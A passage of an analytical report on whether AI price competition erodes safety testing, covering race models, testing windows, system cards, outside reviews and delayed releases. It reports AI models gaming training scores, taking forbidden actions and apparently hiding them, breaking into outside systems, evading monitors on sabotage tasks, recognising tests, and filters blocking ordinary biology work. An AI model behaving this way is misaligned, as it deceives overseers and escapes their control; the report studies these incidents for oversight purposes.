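The model assumes one race with one winner, and it has no customers, courts or regulators. In reality, the lead changes hands every few weeks, and the companies that lose it sell their models too. Price competition can enter the model only through $e$, which is higher if a company loses more business when a rival gets ahead. Taken literally, the formula also fits the evidence poorly. In June 2026 the top two models were nearly tied on Epoch AI's index, so the formula implies that fierce rivals would take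 almost no precautions. Yet OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release that summer to build safeguards. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of each effect than its size.

### When companies can hold to a common standard

Teams in that model can't make a deal. Askell and colleagues consider when companies would keep to a shared standard of safety even though each might gain by breaking it. In their account, a company should cooperate if

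$$pa + (1-p)b > pc + (1-p)d$$

where $p$ is the chance that its rival cooperates. The company gets $a$ if both cooperate, $b$ if it cooperates alone, $c$ if only the rival does and $d$ if neither does. Five conditions therefore favor cooperation: high trust ($p$), a large shared benefit ($a$), little to lose from cooperating alone (a higher $b$), little to gain from cheating (a lower $c$) and a bad outcome when everyone cheats (a lower $d$).

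Suppose two labs can each do a full safety review or a quick one. A lab's payoff is 10 if both do the full review, 4 if only it does, 9 if only its rival does, and 6 if neither does. The full review is then the better choice only if the lab is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do one too. If doing the full review alone were worth 5.5 instead of 4, the lab would need to be only more than one-third sure. But if doing a quick review while its rival did a full one were worth 12 instead of 9, the quick review would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

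Price competition probably discourages review by raising $c$ and lowering $b$. When customers switch easily, a lab that launches early can take more business from one that is still testing.

Frequent releases might help, since Askell and colleagues argue that companies cooperate more easily when they interact repeatedly and can retaliate against one that cheats. But a company can retaliate only if it notices the cheating. It can see a rival's launch date and system card, but not whether the tests took three weeks or a weekend.

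### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

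The player in front at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers recruited 471 people online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Participants chose the unsafe option 58% of the time overall, 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in each of the other two groups.

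Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a separate choice of gambles, would influence how often the player chose the unsafe option. The results did not support either prediction, and the main findings come from exploratory analyses run afterwards.

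The clearest of these is that players copied their rivals. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to 70%. In another, which gives each pair its own baseline, a rival's unsafe choice made the odds only 1.3 times as high for a player who had just chosen safe, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

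Players who had fallen behind did choose unsafe more often than those in front, but the evidence that their position caused this is thin, and weaker than the paper's title implies. Only one of the four main regressions that include race position shows a significant effect. In that regression, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048), but only after a round in which both players had chosen safe. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Without a control for the player's first move, the effect was not significant (p = 0.113). In the two simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe.

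The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone in it had a rival. Someone clicking at random would have chosen unsafe half the time, not far below the observed 58%. The setbacks hurt only the player, whereas a dangerous AI model could hurt everyone else. People playing online for a few pounds are also very different from a company's safety panel. Still, the results give some support to the idea that one competitor's lower standards spread to others, and rather less to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

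### When competition supports review

Experts consider competition dangerous but think countermeasures would help. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical countermeasures, the estimate was no higher than 10%. These estimates are opinions, and experts on AI risk may be more worried than most.

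Competition coexists with careful testing in many industries. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from getting to market quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make failures expensive. If buyers can tell how safe products are and prefer safer ones, unsafe products sell in smaller numbers or at lower prices, so companies have the same reason to invest in safety as in quality.

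Higher revenue raises the cost of accidents as well as delays. If a serious incident cost Anthropic 10% of a year's revenue, the company would lose about $6.5 billion. On the earlier assumptions, a three-week review costs around $210 million, including the delay. The review would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an incident by just over three percentage points. Even a company that cared only about profit could reasonably choose the review if it was thinking beyond the next quarter.

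Business customers seem to care about some kinds of safety. In a survey of 820 decision makers for Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*, productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%) were the leading measures of success with AI, but the consultancy also reports growing attention to reliability and security. However, customers care mainly about harm to themselves. A bank that buys a coding agent wants to know whether it will leak data or delete files, but has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen. Competition is therefore more likely to support tests of reliability and security than tests for the most catastrophic misuse.

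Liability could close part of this gap by making a company pay for harm to outsiders. Some of the optimists Mills describes, including President Trump, expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep companies careful. Liability should work best for harms that a company can afford. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that point. Liability should therefore restrain a company worth $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation at its most recent funding round, more than a small developer with little to lose.

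Reputation is another possible counterweight, especially for Anthropic, which has built its brand around safety. If caution attracts customers and staff, rivals may copy it in a race to the top. Most leading companies now have similar safety frameworks, but Dubach (2026) argues in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove such a race, because shared regulatory pressure could also explain the similarity. Caution can also lose business. After Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, the government retaliated, and the prospectus warns that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, as Nolan reports.

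Cheaper AI also makes automated testing cheaper. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls tenfold a year, automated grading and simulated attacks that cost $1 million this year will cost $10,000 in two years. The savings don't extend to running the newest models, and grading is already a minor expense (it adds about 18% to the cost of each run in *StealthBench*). But faster automated tests also use up less of the time that a model is ahead of its competitors. This is probably the best argument that price competition itself, rather than competition in general, can help review. Independent testers also benefit, though they still need the company's permission to test a model before release.

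Market pressure protects safety review only to the extent that customers can tell a thorough review from a superficial one. A purchasing department can check that a system card exists and count the tests in it, but it can't easily judge whether anyone had time to follow up an odd result. Competition for its business may therefore lead labs to publish longer system cards without spending more time on review.

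## How testing time, outside access and published reports have changed

Some testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release. For more recent models, reported access windows range from a few days to three weeks. But over the same period, companies let more outside organizations test their models and gave some of them deeper access. Most of the decline in testing time came before the price cuts of 2026.

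### Access windows since GPT-4

The best-known figures come from a Financial Times article of April 2025. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) says that eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, told the newspaper they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take months. They had less than a week for the reasoning model o3. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". Windows Central gives the testing time for GPT-4 as "up to six months", which is the maximum and not necessarily the usual time.

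The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access any outside tester had was "more than two weeks". The next option was "more than three weeks", so the figure is between two and three weeks. Anthropic and Meta answered other parts of the survey but left this question blank.

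In July 2026, some testers complained that they had far less time than before, "in some cases just days instead of weeks", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

| Model and date | Access window | Who reported it | Kind of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Up to six months | Testers, via the Financial Times | Longest |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week | OpenAI staff and testers, via the Financial Times | Described as typical, possibly the shortest |
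| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Two to three weeks | OpenAI, in the Future of Life Institute survey | Longest |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Two to three weeks | Google DeepMind, in the same survey | Longest |
| Unnamed models, July 2026 | Days | Some testers, via Axios | Shortest |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | None | eWeek, citing the Financial Times | One tester, the UK institute |

The often-cited drop in testing time from months to days compares the longest testing window for GPT-4 with what may have been the shortest for o3. The longest windows alone fell by nearly 90%, from about 26 weeks for GPT-4 to at most three for GPT-5.5. The shortest windows show no clear trend after 2024, when OpenAI's safety team already had little time to test GPT-4o. According to Windows Central, a source said that staff "planned the launch after-party before knowing if it was safe to launch".

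GPT-4 is also an unusual baseline because OpenAI finished training it before releasing ChatGPT, when the company had less reason to fear that a rival would launch first. Despite the long testing window, the Alignment Research Center did not have access to the final version, according to GPT-4's system card.

People involved in testing o3 blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly also names DeepSeek and other makers of open-weight models. These accounts from people who watched it happen are fairly direct evidence that a race shortened review, but weaker evidence about the effect of prices. DeepSeek had undercut OpenAI a few months earlier, but the big American price cuts began on July 30, 2026, and everything in the table except the Claude Mythos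 5.1 case predates them. The published figures can't show whether the price war has shortened testing time further.

Testers have a reason to keep quiet about short testing periods. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". Anonymous complaints are biased the other way, because testers who had enough time have little reason to contact a reporter.

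### What testers can do with their access

Testers can learn more from a week with an unrestricted model than from a month with the public version. The Future of Life Institute survey, which uses evidence up to June 3, 2026, also covered depth of access, query limits and timing.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
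| Deepest access | Model without refusal training or filters | Model with filters off | Model without refusal training or filters | No answer |
| Query limits | Raised but capped | Raised but capped | Raised but capped | No answer |
| Released the version it tested | Yes, but see below | No, minor changes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside tests before broad internal use | No | No answer | Yes | No answer |

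Testers can measure what a model can do more easily if it has no refusal training, because an ordinary model might decline to answer. No company reported giving the two deeper levels of access listed in the survey, which were permission to fine-tune the model and direct access to its internal workings. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. Anthropic let the same institute read Opus 4.7's full reasoning. This kind of access helps testers find weaknesses faster, which partly makes up for a short testing period.

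Query caps can lengthen testing. If a tester wants to run 1,000 hacking tasks at five million tokens each, and the company allows 500 million tokens a day, the tests take at least ten days, however well they are automated. If four testers share that allowance equally, each needs forty days. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single capped connection with other testers and hit the limit before finishing a large evaluation.

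The answers on tested versions are less clear than the table suggests. According to the index's grading sheet, OpenAI released the same version of GPT-5.5 that went through the final round of safety tests. In the survey appendix, however, OpenAI's answer is "no", followed by an explanation about Gemini 3.1 Pro, so someone probably pasted Google's answer into the wrong column. Google chose the option for companies that describe all later changes in the model's documentation, but added that the Gemini 3.1 Pro card doesn't mention them. Google called the changes very minor, and they may well have been.

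Outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after many OpenAI teams were already using the model. The tests could still change the public release, but they came too late to prevent harm inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that outside tests should happen during training, because a capable misaligned model could do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing safety tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human direction.

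### Late and missing system cards

In spring 2025 Google and OpenAI both released major models without a system card. The delays below are calculated from the dates of the releases and the documents. GPT-4o is included for comparison.

| Model | Released | System card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
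| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | None |

Google defended the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the release was experimental, though the public could already use the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. That description was reasonable, since OpenAI released the stronger o3 two days later. But exempting models on that basis lets a company decide which releases need a report, and GPT-4.1 was a major product for programmers.

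These cases don't show a steady decline, since the longest delay is the oldest and xAI went from publishing six weeks late to publishing on release day. When a card is late, customers have the model before outsiders can check the tests, but the tests themselves may have been done on time. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release.

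A model card published on time can still contain very little. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI assigned Grok 4.1 no risk level under its own safety framework and reported no tests of whether the model could speed up AI research. By May 2026 the institute's index used benchmark scores from Grok 4.3, but its evidence on xAI's dangerous-capability tests still came from the Grok 4.1 card. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro cites a report on the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details of the evaluations.

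DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral published no dangerous-capability results for the models the index examined. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, gave no details of its evaluations and said it had commissioned no outside tests. DeepSeek and Z.ai are among the low-priced rivals that put pressure on American prices, and an American lab that cut its review to the level they have disclosed would have almost none left.

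### Could shorter reviews be just as good?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had helped it shorten its evaluations. This is plausible for much of a company's own testing. OpenAI's suite for GPT-5.5 included 350 virology questions and 15 simulated networks, with 16 attempts to break into each. With enough chips, a company can run all of these tests in parallel over a few days. Specialists did much of this work by hand in 2022. Machines can repeat a test far more often than people can, so a company may learn just as much from such tests in less time.

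But the easiest tests to automate are also losing their value. Anthropic acknowledged in Opus 4.7's system card that leading models had saturated nearly all of its self-contained hacking puzzles, and GPT-5.5 did the same to OpenAI's. Harder replacements take time and money to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious unpublished software flaws. Automation doesn't speed up buying such flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A set of forty would cost $2 million to $4 million, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

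The slowest tests seem to be disappearing from reviews of individual models. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI model's help, which is about the closest anyone can safely come to measuring the real risk. Anthropic ran such trials for Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a new randomized trial by OpenAI after GPT-5's system card, and none in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Outside researchers had earlier run one in a real laboratory, with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models. Short schedules that leave no time for slow methods could explain this pattern, but so could companies seeing no need to repeat an expensive trial for a small upgrade.

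The second reading is partly supported, because many recent releases are small steps. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already tested, and Google regards Gemini 3 Pro as its most recent truly new flagship. When a model barely differs from the last one, testers can reuse what they already know. If OpenAI gave a tester three weeks with every main model, at its 2026 average of one release every 67 days, the tester would have about 114 days of access a year, around a third less than the six months for GPT-4. That is a much smaller drop than the one in testing time per model. With five days per model, the total would be 27 days a year.

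Small steps between models can't explain every short testing window. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, yet the UK institute reported that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Several short windows also can't replace one long one when a problem is slow to emerge. According to TechBriefly, GPT-4's testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. They would have missed those abilities in a three-week window unless they had known where to look.

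More organizations now test at the same time, which makes up for some of the lost weeks. At least seven examined GPT-5.5 or its safeguards before release:

- the US and UK government institutes
- SecureBio, on biology
- Irregular, on cybersecurity
- Apollo Research, on deception
- Gray Swan and FAR.AI, on jailbreaks

If all seven had the full three weeks, they would have spent a combined 21 weeks on the model, not far below the 26 weeks that a single tester could have spent on GPT-4. The real total was probably lower, since three weeks was the upper limit for the longest window. More than fifty individual specialists tested GPT-4, so the number of people may not have risen much. But permanent organizations now bring their own tests and can carry lessons from one model to the next.

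Outside testing organizations are in short supply. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and METR declined to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity. A company can handle frequent releases by running several reviews at once, but outside testers face releases from the whole industry, which produced a flagship model every eight days in 2026 by Segreto's count. They may therefore have to rush their tests even if no single company is rushing.

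Automation explains a good part of the reduction in companies' own testing time, and small upgrades explain some of the rest. Neither accounts well for the complaints of outside testers, who run into query caps, staff shortages and a release date they can't move.

### Whether the evidence is good enough

Longer testing windows would help only if testers could draw firm conclusions from the extra days. The best public evidence on this is METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The practice began with a trial in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside METR's independent review. In the report, they judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low.

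A harsher review followed in May 2026, when METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development to a catastrophic degree. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that appeared after the release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It is sensible to use such evidence to judge a model already on the market, but it isn't available when a lab is deciding whether to release one.

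Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a much more detailed argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

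That last doubt is the most serious for pre-deployment review. If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety will stop being reassuring as models improve, and a method that can't detect a rise in risk won't show when this has happened. A day of testing also reveals less than it used to, because models increasingly recognize tests. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that this may be more common than it believes.

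Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

METR reached a similarly mixed conclusion about another part of the same report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters even if the immediate danger is small, because thresholds are supposed to trigger precautions before the danger arrives.

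Part of the problem is scientific. More time with a model would give testers more data, but they still wouldn't know how to interpret it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

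METR has responded by moving away from assessments timed to model releases. In early 2026 it ran a trial assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for misalignment than tests of one model at its launch. Periodic assessments also don't have to fit the launch schedule, but they can come too late for a particular model. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the mid-July date that Anthropic's report covers, during which Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

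Access for these assessments has grown quickly. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and desks, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. They have far more access than any tester had with GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with the view that outside review is simply declining.

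However, Anthropic can still remove confidential details. In the first major report under the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since publishing research secrets could speed up the race. But it means competition can limit what the public learns from a review even when the reviewers have all the time and access they want.

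## Releases that a company's own review delayed or restricted

In five public cases since 2025, a company delayed a model, restricted who could use it or added major safeguards because of its own safety testing. Three involve Anthropic and two involve OpenAI.

| Model | What testing showed | What the company did | Delay to public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May 2025 | Possible help with biological or chemical weapons | Added stronger filters and security | None announced |
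| gpt-oss (OpenAI), July 2025 | Nothing alarming, but testing was unfinished | Postponed the release | About three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | Could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | Gave access only to selected partners | Nine weeks, until Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), June 2026 | Dangerous skills in hacking and biology | Sent risky requests to a weaker model | None beyond the nine weeks |
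| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), August 2026 | Critical ability in cybersecurity | Paused some work, added safeguards, limited access for hacking | "Several weeks" for parts of the release |

The safeguards in the two cases from 2025 placed little burden on the companies. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon, so it launched the model with filters for a narrow set of requests and better protection against theft of the model. The next month, OpenAI described stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

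Sam Altman postponed gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on July 11, 2025, a few days before its planned launch. A company can't recall an open-weight model, which makes extra testing more valuable than usual. OpenAI staff deliberately retrained the model for misuse, found it still fell short of the High threshold, and released it on August 5. OpenAI was giving the model away, so the delay cost it little direct revenue. A Chinese rival, Moonshot, released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day Altman announced the delay.

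### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

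Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy remained low. Management therefore went beyond the written rules when it imposed the company's strictest limit on any model in the table. This counts in the company's favor, but it also means that Anthropic could have released the model in April without breaking its policy.

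The public version, Fable 5, came out on June 9, 63 days after the April announcement. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, later put the delay at four months. Even counting from February 24, when staff had only an early version, the wait was about three and a half months. The true delay was probably closer to 63 days, because a company normally needs some time between first using a model internally and launching it.

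If a new model raises revenue by 5%, a nine-week delay would cost Anthropic about $560 million at its July revenue. The real cost was probably lower. Anthropic earned less per week in spring because its revenue was still growing, and it may not have had enough computing capacity to sell the model widely. Mythos Preview was more than twice the price of Fable 5, and Anthropic planned to remove even Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity to keep offering it there.

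Anthropic probably gave up little time in first place by not releasing Mythos Preview publicly on April 7. A public release might have led for about three weeks at most, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. Mythos Preview was no stronger than Fable 5's underlying model, according to Anthropic, and Fable 5 only matched GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch AI's index in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted these skills, reserving unrestricted access to its most cyber-capable models for vetted users.

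In June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Cybersecurity partners got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Everyone else got Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers check requests and pass risky ones to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. Anthropic found that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and users still got an answer from Opus. The commercial cost was therefore small, except among customers such as biologists, whose ordinary work the classifiers often blocked.

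Anthropic was open about wanting to launch Fable quickly and accepted overly broad filters to do so. A crude filter takes less time to build than a precise one, so in this case haste made the safeguards broader. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company was releasing Fable because it had become more confident in its safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Commercial motives may also have played a part, since the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, and Fable cost twice as much as Opus 4.8.

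### GPT-6 Astra and the August training pause

When OpenAI announced on August 7 that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. This suggests the delay was the company's own choice.

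Astra came out 27 days after the announcement, but the planned launch date isn't public, so the delay could be shorter or longer than that. This is the clearest case of a test result holding up a launch, yet the delay isn't visible from release dates alone, because the gap before Astra was close to OpenAI's average for the year.

OpenAI also paused some training that summer. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

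OpenAI's two-week pause is weaker evidence for the power of review than the Astra delay, because it came after a real attack, and a review is supposed to catch problems before one happens. OpenAI later wrote that the pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. It used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. The preliminary Astra results added to the pressure to pause.

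The launch delay may have cost OpenAI less than the safeguards. If Astra raised the company's revenue of roughly $6.7 billion a quarter by 5%, a four-week delay would have cost about $100 million. The monitoring OpenAI added to training and testing uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and the company runs a similar system whenever customers use Astra with tools. If that system has the same overhead, a task that costs $1 to serve without monitoring would cost $1.20 with it.

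A price war gives a company more reason to cut the recurring cost of monitoring than to avoid a one-time delay. Astra's high price leaves money for monitoring, but a similar model at a fifth of the price would leave much less. A company could save money by monitoring a smaller share of use, without changing its launch date or shortening its system card.

Anthropic paused some of its training, although earlier coverage suggested that only OpenAI had paused. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, disclosed that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks after its own models gained unauthorized access to real systems.

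Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models because some of the incidents had happened in a tester's environment. The pause was a sensible precaution, but it reduced the time available for outside review. Anthropic announced that the tests had resumed on August 31 and launched Fable 5.1 the next day. It did not say how much testing time the new model had lost.

### How much force the reviews had

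These cases are evidence that companies sometimes act before a danger is certain. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra, when neither company could rule out a dangerous ability in its model. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss without having found an alarming result.

But none of the restrictions was very expensive. Even the high estimate of what restricting Mythos Preview cost Anthropic is less than 1% of a year's revenue at the company's July rate. The public eventually got every model in the table, or a version of it with safeguards, and the longest wait was about nine weeks. Review can delay a launch by weeks, but nobody has yet seen whether it could make a company hold back a flagship model for six months while a rival took its customers, or abandon one.

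Restrictions can also bring commercial benefits. In September, Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises its capabilities to customers and investors. These benefits lower the net financial cost of restricting a release. The companies' stated reasons could still be true, since the hacking results were real.

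This list is probably incomplete, because a company can delay a model without announcing it. The two formal requests for delay from OpenAI's board safety committee may have concerned models not listed here. An Anthropic spokesperson has also said that the company delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Google, Meta or xAI may have had similar delays, or their reviews may have less influence.

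Some of Anthropic's slowdowns came well before any release decision. In February 2026, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to manipulate how training tasks scored it, so they went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the tasks. In April, the company stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt its checks, and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. The April measures were probably expensive, and they show that Anthropic sometimes puts caution ahead of speed. But training checks and security needs led to these decisions, so they are weak evidence of how much power a review has once a finished model is ready to sell.

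### Warnings that did not stop a release

Anthropic released Fable 5 with an unresolved warning about its safeguards. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty program without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window". Anthropic said that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. That goal is reasonable, but giving the institute more time would have shown how slow and costly a universal jailbreak was.

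Anthropic also gave partners access to Mythos Preview despite doubts about its own tests. Staff discovered late in the process that they had been at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and trusting its written reasoning too much. They had also seen models take forbidden actions in rare cases, and occasionally seem to hide them. Anthropic wrote that it was not confident it had found every problem of this kind. Giving access only to partners reduced the danger of misuse but didn't resolve these doubts.

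OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI released Astra despite these monitoring concerns, reasoning that most of these results came from tests in which staff had told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was better behaved overall.

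OpenAI had good evidence for the second point. It built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI relies on monitoring as a backup if alignment fails, and Astra made monitoring less reliable.

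In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also became less confident in its assessment of its most capable models, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in their abilities. The company still did not broadly slow development, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

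Companies have delayed or restricted releases mostly because of abilities that outsiders could misuse, especially hacking. Signs that a model might be misaligned, or that tests and monitors were becoming less reliable, have led to extra safeguards or further research but have not clearly stopped a launch. One likely reason is that OpenAI's framework has thresholds for dangerous abilities but none for how much of a model's reasoning people must be able to monitor. Hacking is also easier to demonstrate, since a working attack on a web browser is harder to dispute than a drop in monitoring scores.

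### Keeping a model for internal use

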